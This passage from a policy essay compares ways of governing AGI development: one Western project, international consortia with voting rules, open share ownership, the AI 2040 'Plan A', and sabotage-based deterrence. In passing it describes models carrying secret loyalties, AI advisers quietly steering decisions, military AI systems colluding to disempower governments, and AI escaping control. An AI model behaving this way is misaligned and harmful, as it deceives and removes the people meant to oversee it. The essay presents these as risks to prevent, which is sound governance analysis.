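A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project might compete with each other and regulation could have slowed the separate companies anyway. It would also remove some useful competition. Rival companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's models, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

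Merging the Western projects could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling all Western chips should speed up the project and lengthen its lead, which would allow it to slow down later, when AI becomes dangerous. But a merged project might be bureaucratic and less inventive. China might respond by merging its own developers or by trying to delay the Americans, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips. As with a national Manhattan Project, a government set on beating China would also find it hard to pause. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that the race would become more intense.

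The most certain drawback of a single project is that it would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any of the separate companies, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to expose its misconduct. With no competitors, it would have little reason to sell its best AI quickly or cheaply, so everyone else would have weaker tools. It would probably also grow closer to the US government, because the president can pay more attention to one project than to five. The size of the increase in concentration is uncertain. It might be small if the separate companies were going to concentrate power anyway, or if the single project had very good internal checks.

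The arguments about the security of model weights are also closely balanced. A single project would have fewer separate systems to protect and could use the government's best defences. But it would be a more attractive target, and spies might target it earlier. If it grew very large, it might also have more staff and buildings to guard than the separate companies combined. Hadshar and Davidson think the weights would be harder to steal, but that thieves would put more effort into stealing them. Because China is highly capable and strongly motivated, they expect centralising to do more to keep weights from weaker groups than from China.

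They tentatively conclude that centralising is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. They are more confident that nobody should feel sure centralising would be good. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

Whether one project is safer depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. Suppose a single project would cut that risk by a fifth but add five percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and suppose the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of losing control is 10%, centralising would reduce it by only two points, less than the five it adds to the risk of dictatorship. If the risk is 50%, the reduction would be ten points, and centralising looks better. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, so someone much more worried about it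 could accept the rest of their analysis and still favour a single project.

Their verdict also depends on the US government restraining a race between private companies and providing or requiring strong security at each of them. That looked more plausible in 2024 than it does now, when the government relies on a voluntary accord. But doubt about the government is a weak argument for centralising, since the same government would probably oversee the single project. China's shortage of chips is a better argument. Hadshar and Davidson accept that if China lacked the computing power to respond, a merger might lengthen America's lead and so reduce racing.

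### Checks built into a single project

A single project would need strong internal checks. Hadshar and Davidson hadn't seen a plan for them that came close to being robust enough, and they wondered what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring them. Competition makes companies share their technology, because they would lose customers if they didn't. Without competitors, a single project would share its technology only if a rule required it, and somebody would have to enforce that rule against the most powerful organisation in the world.

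One way to limit the project is to separate training from the sale of services. Forethought suggests that the project could do only safety tests and pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. The project then couldn't charge monopoly prices to the public or build a business empire. Western companies also wouldn't race to train bigger models, because only the project could train them.

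But the project would still have the best models, and would probably use them for its own research. The companies would need it for every new model, so they might be afraid to complain. A secret loyalty added during pre-training might also survive the companies' changes to the models and reach all their customers. If the project broke the rules, the companies could fall back on their own chips and the models they already had. That would give them real bargaining power while those models were nearly as good as the project's latest, but very little once the project was far ahead.

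Cotra's first proposal, that companies must sell any model they use internally, deals with this more directly. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar proposal. If competitors could use every intermediate model, no laboratory could easily stay far ahead, and laboratories would gain less by racing to automate AI research. A single project has no competitors, but governments, universities and other companies could use its models to examine what it was doing.

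The project could hide a model from its buyers. Finding it would require an inspector with the right to enter the project's data centres, who would have to account for everything running on its chips. The project could also stop selling its models. Customers would then lose access at once unless they had a copy of the weights to run themselves.

In Forethought's version of the idea, the leading developer does hand over weights. It would have to sell other developers any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute behind its best one. (Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips.) The others would be behind by about as long as the leader took to increase its effective compute tenfold, whether that was a month or a year. The gap in capability would stay roughly the same even in an intelligence explosion, which is when Cotra expects a lead to grow. But more organisations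 would hold powerful weights, and a thief could steal from the least careful of them.

Even with limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself, one project could still be the only one with a model good enough to help it take power. Altman said on a podcast released on 6 December 2026 that there should be such limits, and that they seem more important than letting everybody use models before developers use them for automated research. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, quotes him as having little confidence that unrestricted self-improvement would go well, which is a good reason for limits if the main worry is losing control of AI.

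Selling everything to everyone would also arm criminals. Davidson and colleagues would instead share each ability with the people who need it to keep the project in check:

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Designing weapons | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing the work |
| Hacking | First those who protect critical systems, under close monitoring |
| AI research | The project's employees and outside auditors |
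| Strategy and planning | The public where safe; otherwise staff, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

Access on these terms would probably let in far fewer criminals than an open sale, while denying the project's leaders a monopoly. But it relies on the leaders to admit what their models can do.

Cotra also proposes training models to obey the law instead of the company. Unlike the other remedies, this doesn't depend on anyone outside being strong enough to punish a person who gives an illegal order, because the model would refuse it. Soldiers and officials can refuse such orders, and models trained this way would preserve that check when automation replaces them.

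The law is not always clear enough for law-abiding AI to prevent misuse. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each claim that the other is breaking the law, and the AI would have to decide which to believe. Some dangerous acts may also be legal. Davidson and colleagues give the example of creating secret loyalties in AI systems, which they think rules should forbid separately. A ruler who controlled the legislature could change the law and have law-abiding AI enforce it.

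The owner could also retrain the model. To make this harder, Davidson and colleagues want different human teams to control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work. They also want several people to review all the code. Finally, they suggest taking a digital fingerprint of each finished model, which is a short code computed from its weights. Changing even one weight would almost certainly change the code, so if several independent organisations keep the fingerprint, they can check later whether anyone has altered the model. The check works only if they can inspect the model that is actually running, and it can't detect a loyalty that was already in the model when the fingerprint was taken.

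All of these remedies therefore need outside audit. To search properly for secret loyalties, auditors need access to the model's internal workings, its training data, and preferably the code and the records of who changed it. Developers guard this information closely. In October 2026, 龙 reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had improperly shared information with an outside body, and that the dismissals made some employees privately worry about the company's commitment to safety. Companies could set up a shared standards body to do some of the auditing, but a single project would have no rivals to set one up with. Its auditors might also need the project's own AI to understand its latest models, and that AI could have the hidden loyalty they were looking for.

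Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. They reply that one person can't remove all of them, such as a legislature's own powers of oversight, and that some leaders will only think of seizing power if they see an easy opportunity. Governments would therefore have to set up the checks while the project still needed their money, chips and electricity, because afterwards they might have nothing to threaten it with.

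### Would several projects be any safer?

Having several projects protects people from the failure of one project's checks only if the others can stop a project that has been taken over. Suppose a would-be dictator has a 10% chance of gaining control of any particular project. With three independent projects, the chance of controlling at least one rises to 27%, while the chance of controlling all three falls to 0.1%. Three projects are much safer than one if two honest projects can stop a dishonest one, but more dangerous if the dishonest one is too far ahead or strikes too quickly to be stopped.

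The projects must also be independent, and a few large companies may not be. Their leaders could agree to divide up the market or withhold their best models from everyone else. The AI systems might also collude without their leaders' involvement. Cotra warns that if American and Chinese military AI systems, trained in broadly similar ways, both escaped human control, they could cooperate to disempower both governments even if their goals differed.

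The companies might also end up under one government's control. The leading developers today are all American, so a single president could try to take control of all of them. Hadshar describes a fictional case in which an American company, Apex AI, automates AI research in 2029 and its rivals follow within months. Fearing China, the government puts all American AI development under one secret council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers, which subtly favour Apex's interests. By 2035 its executives could seize control of the council but don't need to, because the AI already steers every major decision their way. The case illustrates how several competing projects could quickly become one, though not how likely that is.

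The cost of training may also push the industry toward a single project, because fewer companies can afford each new generation of models. Forethought doubts that this must end in a monopoly. If the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two developers can split the market and both make money. The government can also get what it needs through contracts, as it does with arms manufacturers, without merging the developers.

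Davidson and colleagues recommend buying military AI from several developers, which would help protect a country if one developer's AI were secretly loyal to someone. It would do little to stop a president whom all the developers had agreed to obey, so Davidson and colleagues also want a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Congress and the courts would have to enforce it against the president, and they would probably need capable AI of their own that the president couldn't switch off.

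## An international project shared by many states

Supporters of an international project accept much of the case for a single developer, especially the extra time it would have for safety, but hope to prevent a dictatorship by making several governments share control. For them, the main attraction is that a president in charge of the only AGI project could dismiss officials and pressure companies at home, but couldn't dismiss another country's government, such as Japan's.

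The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested a "CERN for AI" at a summit in Geneva in 2017, according to GCSP, a security policy centre in the city. Others have since worked out detailed designs. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory led by Europe. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a body that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

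| | European CERN for AI | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | EU states and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Any state that signs the treaty | Nine founders led by the US; other states and companies can buy shares |
| Who votes | One delegate per state, with votes partly weighted by investment | No voting rule | States, in proportion to their shares |
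| Who holds the weights | The laboratory, which can license models to trusted companies | One guarded site, cut off from the internet | The founders, each with an encrypted part |
| What is forbidden outside | Nothing | Training runs above a limit, suggested as 10²⁴ operations | Unapproved training runs above 10²⁷ operations, for members and for others that want the benefits |
| How benefits are shared | Products and revenue go to contributors | Fairly among all signatories | Profits follow shares, with 10% of shares reserved for states in good standing |

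### Pooling research

The European laboratory would add one more competitor to the race, because it would leave other developers free to carry on. Petropoulos and colleagues want €30–35 billion for its first three years, mostly for data centres, and hope it will make AI more trustworthy and Europe less dependent on foreign technology. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on LessWrong, argues more broadly that the versions that would greatly improve safety, such as pausing development and merging all the companies, are probably unrealistic.

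Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, proposes a more ambitious version that would eventually include every country. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he suggests that the members first build secure chips and data centres together, then work on safety, and only then combine their efforts to make AI more capable. One company could start by contributing 1% of its computing power, a second could match it, and the first could then raise its share to 3%. Members could also make promises that bind them only once enough others have signed. Brundage wants to centralise the technology but spread decisions about it widely. He would leave some decisions to people chosen at random, because a government with its own secret project might use its vote to slow the shared one.

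MAGIC would start with a ban on training AI models with more than a set amount of computing power. Cloud companies would refuse to run training above the limit, and member states would stop selling advanced chips to countries that stayed out. The limit would have to fall over time, because better methods let developers do more with the same computing power. The consortium would first try to build models that were no more capable than existing ones but provably safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to more capable models, and if it failed, it would stop and wait for a scientific breakthrough.

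Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would agree to any of this, and they don't explain how members would settle a dispute. *Taking control* (2023), which includes MAGIC in a wider set of policies, would allow innovation once "world leaders and AI experts" had judged it safe and beneficial. That standard would be hard to apply when the leaders disagreed with the experts or with one another.

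### Voting on a dangerous model

Intelsat had precise voting rules for such disputes. In the early 1960s the United States was far enough ahead in communications satellites to build a network alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, so it included its allies. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the agreement they signed in 1964. The United States had 60.1% of the votes but needed another 12.5% for important decisions, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days, some of these decisions needed only another 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that much, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it forever.

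In Forethought's version for AGI, the United States gets 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) get 15% between them. Another 10% is for countries in good standing, meaning those that don't attack members or train frontier models without permission, and the remaining 23% is for sale. Routine decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include deploying a model, releasing its weights, and choosing the fundamental goals and rules that developers train it to follow.

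Suppose the project has a model that is very good at discovering drugs but could also help a biologist design a dangerous virus. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand want to deploy it, while the other four founders want another year of tests. Deployment requires the support of six of the nine founders, so the project can't deploy the model, however many voting shares the supporters have. If a sixth founder joined them and the eight smaller founders had equal shares, the supporters would have about 61% of the votes and would still need votes from some countries outside the founding group.

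Forethought also drafted a treaty for the project, which requires two-thirds of the votes but leaves out the separate vote of the founders. Companies can buy shares but can't vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, and the project counted only the shares that carry votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. Without the founders' vote, that would be enough to deploy the model over everyone else's objections.

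The European laboratory would probably need a larger coalition. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest a weighted supermajority for major decisions but leave the exact numbers open. Suppose the laboratory had 30 members, with half the votes divided equally and half in proportion to funding, and deploying a model required two-thirds of the votes. If four countries each paid 15% of the budget, they would have about 37% of the votes. If the other 26 members paid equal amounts, the four would need support from 13 of them to deploy it. Together the four could block deployment, but none could do so alone. The United States would have a veto in Forethought's project, which is one reason it might join.

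Even after a vote against deploying a model, the project could still use it for research, including research on its successor. Forethought's treaty requires a supermajority to approve a policy for scaling up AI safely, but its list of major decisions doesn't include starting a particular training run. The treaty could add multiparty control, in which several parties have to approve a risky training run before it can start. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the ways governments could use their control of compute.

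Forethought also wants to stop the United States from taking the model. One method it suggests is Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret, such as the key to the encrypted weights, among several people so that nobody can recover it alone. Suppose the secret is a number that any two of three people should be able to recover. Each person gets one point on a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one person learns nothing about the number, but two people can combine their points to determine the line. To let any six of nine founders recover the secret, the method uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

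This protects a stored model better than one in use. Somebody has to decrypt the weights to run them, and half the project's computing power would be in the United States. The leaders of the founding states would therefore also have kill switches for the data centres. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes in a footnote that the United States might refuse this. A milder alternative is for each founder to own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own.

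### Shares instead of a treaty

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a way to share control of AGI without a joint government project. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments all over the world could buy their shares. Even rival powers could invest, perhaps up to 20% per country. The host government, probably the American one, would still regulate the companies and could block unsafe products. But it would promise not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreign investors to sell their shares.

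Bostrom's main argument is that this could start immediately. Courts have long experience of enforcing company law, and private investors could provide money that governments might struggle to find. The leading companies would prefer it to nationalisation or to working as contractors for an international body. A treaty could take years, and a new organisation would be untested just when AI was changing fastest. If AGI is only a few years away, a modest arrangement already in place may be more useful than a better one that governments are still negotiating.

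Wide ownership would also give powerful people in many countries a financial reason to oppose a seizure. A company could make a seizure harder still by putting data centres abroad and letting other countries shut down those in the United States. For example, nine countries might each send regular coded messages, and the data centres would run only while messages from at least four countries arrived. Stopping the data centres would then require at least six countries to withhold their messages.

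Bostrom argues that open investment would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. Global share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A project that belonged equally to all Americans and to nobody else would score 0.96. Both are extremely unequal, and the comparison is little help in judging whether open investment would be fairer than an Intelsat for AGI.

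Votes could be even more concentrated than wealth. Bostrom imagines ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares, for founders and other key parties, with 1,000 votes each. If 1% of the shares were special, they would carry 91% of the votes. He gives these numbers only as an illustration and would like voting power to be widely spread, but today's owners may not want to give theirs up. One commenter on the LessWrong version of Bostrom's proposal accepts the idea only if the existing owners' stakes are massively diluted.

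Open investment would not stop anyone else from building AGI. Bostrom doubts that China would now abandon its own efforts in return for shares, although owning some might make it less desperate to win. He makes the same objection to a project modelled on CERN or Intelsat, which would not remove competitors unless the states capable of building AGI also agreed to close their own projects. If they became willing to do that, he argues, they might do it for a company too. But he accepts that they might trust an intergovernmental body more than an American firm, and most of the tax on the company's profits would go to the United States.

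A shareholder's rights depend on a government that will enforce them and a company that can't defy that government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that company boards weren't designed to control political power, and that a chief executive with AGI might outwit or ignore the board. Bostrom proposes his model for the period before full superintelligence and thinks governance may need fundamental changes after that.

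### What the Soviet Union refused

Governments have tried before to put a dangerous technology under a single international owner. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an authority that would own or manage every potentially dangerous nuclear activity in the world, starting with the uranium mines. The officials and scientists behind the idea thought inspections alone would fail, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. Under their plan, any such plant the authority didn't run would be a violation, so inspectors wouldn't have to guess what its owners intended. MAGIC applies the same reasoning to large training runs.

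A state that accepted the Baruch Plan would have given up its bomb programme, control of its uranium and much of its secrecy. It also could not have used a Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would have given up its bombs, but only after the control system was working.

The Soviet Union objected to that order of events. It would have had to let foreigners survey its territory and halt its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. If the agreement collapsed, the Americans would still know how to make more. Soviet leaders also expected the United States and its friends to outvote them in the new authority, which would have had power over Soviet industry. Their delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all countries first ban and destroy atomic weapons and work out controls afterwards, but the Americans refused to disarm on the basis of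 a promise. In December the commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan then failed in the Security Council. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so he might have refused any version.

China could raise many of the same objections to an Intelsat for AGI. It would have to stop training frontier models and accept a minority stake in a project that the United States dominated, with no guarantee that the Americans would honour the agreement after reaching AGI.

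The comparison has limits, and some of them favour an agreement on AI. Brundage points out that armies created nuclear weapons, whereas companies are creating AI, so the negotiations would involve different people with different interests. The Baruch Plan covered all nuclear fission, but an AI project could cover only frontier models. Advanced chips also depend on a few firms, including ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. North Korea, by contrast, managed to build nuclear weapons fairly cheaply. Brundage's plan to pool computing power a few per cent at a time might also avoid the dispute over who gives up their advantage first, at least in the early stages.

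AI is harder in other ways. Inspectors can watch workers dismantle a bomb, but they can't prove that nobody kept a copy of a model. And the Soviet Union took only four years to match the American atomic bomb, whereas a country that fell behind in an intelligence explosion might never catch up. That risk makes an agreement more valuable, but also makes it more frightening to trust the other side first.

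### Speed and domination

Even without such distrust, negotiations could take too long. Forethought replies that governments set up Intelsat in two years by starting with a small group of allies and signing a temporary agreement. But two years is a long time when the leading AI companies are only months apart. Those allies also had no realistic way to build a rival network, so they had little choice but to accept American terms. Countries that supply essential chipmaking equipment today have more bargaining power and might hold out for a better deal. A small group of allies would also leave out China, whose participation would do the most to end the race.

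The strongest member might also run the project for its own benefit. In Forethought's version, the United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make all the routine decisions, and American companies would probably do the work. India has about 18% of the world's people but would get just under 1% of the shares as a country in good standing. Forethought admits that this under-represents most of humanity, but doubts that the United States would join on terms less favourable to it. It argues that other countries would be much better off with real influence over a few decisions than with none, which is what they would have if the United States went ahead alone. In a shared project, a would-be dictator in Washington would have to persuade, deceive or overpower several allied governments as well as the institutions at home.

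More members would provide more checks, but also more opportunities for spies. Bostrom thinks it would be very hard for a project with staff from all over the world to keep its models secret. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore invite as many countries as possible to join the ban and share the benefits, but give only a small, carefully vetted group access to the most sensitive research.

### A project that governs the world

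If the project succeeded and an intelligence explosion followed, its board could become something like a world government. In Forethought's account, the board would have the final say over what the AI is trained to do, and therefore over the later systems the AI helps to build. If those systems gave the project a decisive strategic advantage, the board would decide what happened to everybody, and although it might choose to give power back, nobody could force it to.

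An international project could be even harder to resist than a national one. Other countries might restrain the United States by threatening war or refusing to supply chipmaking equipment. If the countries that make the equipment were members, outsiders would lose much of that leverage. The only effective checks would then be inside the project, so much would depend on whether the founders could really use their votes and kill switches.

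Forethought still prefers a coalition to a single government, because the other members could resist if one became authoritarian. It also prefers a coalition of democracies to a vote of all humanity. It argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a far greater improvement than moving from there to eight billion. That is true if each tenfold increase counts equally, but this measure makes it easy to overlook the billions of people left out. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

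Each country's number of votes in the coalition would be fixed, since a country able to create digital citizens could otherwise multiply its population and take over. Countries outside the coalition would receive benefits and a promise that the project would not violate their sovereignty. Without these, they might steal the weights or attack the data centres before the project was finished.

Members might also find it impossible to leave, because they would have closed their own frontier projects and would have no comparable AI of their own. Forethought proposes making the first treaty temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is earlier. Intelsat also began with a temporary agreement, and its permanent one capped the American vote at 40%. But the United States had expected its lead in satellites to shrink. If its lead in AI were growing, it would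 have little reason to give up votes, and after an intelligence explosion the other members might have no way to make it do so.

The project might also discover that it couldn't make superintelligence safe. Brundage argues that it could then slow down and use its staff and computers for useful applications of existing AI. He doesn't say how governments would close the project if it became ineffective or dangerous, but thinks they should discuss this before they start. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that any centralised project prepare detailed plans for an unacceptable risk or an attempt by insiders to seize power. She also suggests that it develop ways to check that countries were obeying an agreement to limit AI, so that members could turn to such an agreement if they decided that nobody should finish the work.

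## Several rivals bound by treaty and deterrence

Countries that don't trust a shared project could keep their own developers and agree on limits instead. Each country would need to be able to see what the others were doing and stop any that came close to dominating the rest.

The most detailed plan of this kind is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described a race to superintelligence that ended in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. *AI 2040* describes Plan A, which is what the group recommends governments do instead, not what it predicts they will do.

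### How Plan A works

In the scenario, AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, and in 2029 the United States and China make a deal. Each country declares its AI chips and lets the other inspect them. Nobody trains new models for about six months while the two governments set up monitoring. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says China might agree if its leaders come to fear losing control of AI, or if they realise that America's advantage in chips will keep them behind. He thinks they probably believe neither yet.

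The deal doesn't depend on finding every chip. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, reports an estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If a country hid the other 1.5% in a secret project, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage, by the plan's estimate. Some people think a small secret project could move much faster. Kokotajlo replies that if so, today's giant data centres could produce superintelligence within months, and the present race is even more dangerous than it looks. His reply is a good reason to prefer Plan A to a race, but it doesn't show that inspectors would find the secret project in time.

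Once training resumes, companies have to follow a policy called total research transparency, which means publishing almost everything about their research, including training code, model designs and experimental results. Outsiders can also run experiments. Only the model weights, customers' data and a few other sensitive details stay private. Companies that have fallen behind can copy the leader's methods, so dozens of companies around the world catch up. This transparency also makes secret loyalties much harder to hide, because rivals who would gain from exposing one can examine how the model was trained.

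Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, explains in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* why this would help. When METR recently assessed the risks at several AI companies, it had to write its questions in advance and show that each was clearly relevant. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and for months only a few METR employees could discuss them. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knows of an unlocked door, without seeing the blueprints. If research were public, any expert could follow up an unexpected clue.

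But governments would have to force powerful companies to give up valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Cotra therefore expects a weaker system that relies on outside auditors. Kokotajlo would welcome that too, but warns that companies could corrupt or fool the auditors, or break the rules between visits.

Publishing research could also help people outside the deal. One commenter on *AI 2040* pointed out that new methods might make existing open-weight models dangerous. Another feared that researchers would publish an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI no longer needed a giant data centre. Public research is therefore riskier the more progress depends on ideas rather than on chips, which inspectors can count.

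The governments also ban intelligence explosions and jointly raise a limit on AI capability, slowly enough that a company can't turn a six-month lead into dominance. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and use huge numbers of copies to work out how to make superintelligence safe. In the scenario this succeeds, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. If it failed, the pause could continue indefinitely. Life would still change very quickly. The authors expect the economy to double roughly every year, and only 8% of Americans to have jobs by 2036–37.

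Meanwhile, the world keeps building data centres, so if the deal collapsed in 2033, developers would have many more chips than in 2029. A step that would once have taken a year might take a month. The proposal would therefore let the United States and China destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. New chips could need regular codes from the rival country to keep working. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where a rival could seize them without attacking the owner's home territory. Either way, a country that broke the deal would be left with roughly the computing power it had when the deal began.

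### The authors' other plans

The table compares Plan A with four other ways the United States could respond. "Winner" means one company or country that gains a decisive strategic advantage.

| Plan | What the United States does | How there could still be a winner |
|---|---|---|
| A | Makes a deal with China that both can verify | The deal breaks down and the race resumes |
| B | Slows down slightly and sabotages Chinese AI | The sabotage works, leaving America far ahead |
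| C | Spends its lead over China on safety | The lead runs out after a few months and the race goes on |
| D | Lets companies race | An intelligence explosion turns a small lead into a huge one |
| S | Negotiates a shutdown of AI development | The shutdown ends and the race resumes |

The *AI 2040* forecast rates Plan D the most likely, at 25% to 50%, and puts Plan A at 3% to 15%, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*. In July, however, Kokotajlo gave Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance. Even if governments adopted Plan A, he thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%. His biggest worry is that regulators would approve a dangerous model by mistake, most likely in the first few years, while they were still learning.

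The group has also run about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In roughly ten of them, the United States and China had already agreed in principle to something like Plan A, and these games went much better on average than the others. But the plan's designers organised the games, and these ten skipped the hardest step, which is reaching that agreement. Some still ended badly. In about two, governments restricted computing power without making research public and learned little about safety. A new administration then removed the restrictions, and AI took over.

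### Objections to Plan A

People who doubt that superintelligence is coming soon have an obvious reason to reject the plan. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, TheZvi disagrees with them but accepts that they should oppose the plan.

Other critics take the danger seriously but find the politics implausible. A reader commenting on the launch post for AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* asked why a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it to private companies. AI companies are unpopular, so a candidate could win votes by promising to take them over. That would put all the leading American developers under one president, which is what Plan A tries to avoid.

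Kokotajlo replies that political limits can shift very fast. The Trump administration went from opposing AI regulation to ordering a halt to the deployment of a Claude model. The United States allied with the Soviet Union after Hitler invaded it. These examples show that governments can change course suddenly, but the order about Claude required no agreement with a rival, and the wartime alliance had a common enemy that both sides could see.

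China might also see no need for a deal. It leads the world in batteries, drones and industrial robots, and its leaders may not believe that being a few months behind in AI could be fatal. Kokotajlo accepts that if China caught up it would have less reason to sign, though the United States would then have more.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo criticised the focus on a race with China, and Kokotajlo has since changed his mind. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. For example, it could require them to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, which now take perhaps half. He expects this to slow China as well, because Chinese developers copy so much from American ones. Starting at home would also save time, which matters because Kokotajlo thinks it about as likely as not that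 AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, before the deal in his own scenario.

The plan also has no procedure for settling disputes. Suppose a Chinese company develops AI that keeps learning on the job, Chinese regulators approve it, and American officials think it is dangerous. The Americans could protest, impose tariffs, or destroy China's new data centres and lose their own in return. Critics doubt that either government would leave so much of its economy open to attack by a rival without agreed rules. Kokotajlo replies that even this loose arrangement is much better than a race, and that he would welcome a better one. Voting is the obvious way to settle disputes, but China would probably refuse to join a body that could outvote it, as the Soviet Union did in 1946.

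Some critics fear that the monitoring would lead to authoritarian rule. Equipment that checks what data centres are doing could also let governments read people's conversations with AI, which by the 2030s might cover most of business and politics. The plan includes privacy rules, but a government could break them and keep the rest of the deal, because China, for example, would have little reason to punish the United States for spying on Americans.

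The plan would also ban new advanced open-weight models. This would make it harder for terrorists to design a pathogen, but would also prevent people from running the best AI on machines that no government monitors. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban and with much more private use, and that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D. One author conceded that without the ban, terrorists would probably engineer pandemics eventually, but hoped that better defences would prevent the worst outcomes.

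Public research would make it harder for a president to make AI secretly loyal to him, but it wouldn't stop a president who seized power openly. In one war game that began with Plan A, the players worked out how to make AI safe, but the American president still became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Kokotajlo agrees that transparency isn't enough by itself, but he argues that seizing power is harder when many companies have similar AI and the public can see how they train it.

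### Deterrence without a treaty

The threat of sabotage might restrain rivals even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no superpower would stand by while a rival built AI that could dominate it. The threatened state might start with cyberattacks that spoil the rival's training runs, and go as far as missile strikes on data centres and power plants. A state that expects such attacks has good reason not to try for dominance.

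They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side starts a nuclear war because the other would retaliate. They think the world is already close to this situation. To keep it stable, they want states to explain in advance how they would respond to threatening projects, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what happens inside them.

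The more a state values winning the race, the more reliable the threat of sabotage has to be to deter it. Suppose the state gains V if it wins and loses L if a rival stops it by sabotage, which happens with probability p. Its expected loss from trying exceeds its expected gain if pL is greater than (1 − p)V, so p must be greater than V/(V + L). If V is nine times L, p has to be above 90%. But if the rival is 80% likely to notice the project in time, 80% likely to be able to stop it, and 80% likely to be willing to, p is only about 51%. Deterrence works better on leaders who fear losing control of superintelligence, because they have less to gain from winning.

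Wildeford is sceptical of the theory in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, while Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend it in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Deterrence depends most on detection, attribution, the ability to strike, and limited escalation.

Detection is probably the weakest. Radar can show an incoming missile, but there is no equally clear sign of an intelligence explosion. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* recounts that the Soviet Union hid the true size of a biological weapons programme employing about 40,000 people until defectors revealed it. An automated AI project could employ far fewer people and so have fewer potential defectors. Kokotajlo, however, assumes that Chinese spies have already thoroughly penetrated the American AI companies. Spies could report that a powerful model exists, but might not be able to tell whether it was weeks or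 years from giving its owner a decisive advantage.

A state also has to know whose project it is dealing with, which is easy if the project is in one enormous data centre but harder if a company rents chips in several countries. The target has to recognise sabotage when it happens. Training runs can fail for ordinary reasons, so a government might blame a rival for an accident, or mistake sabotage meant as a warning for a bug and carry on.

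Today's data centres are large and easy to find, so a major power could probably damage them. But the developer would still have its methods, and perhaps copies of its weights elsewhere. It could spread its next project over many sites or move it underground. Sabotage would therefore delay the developer, and the attacker might have to keep repeating it against better defences.

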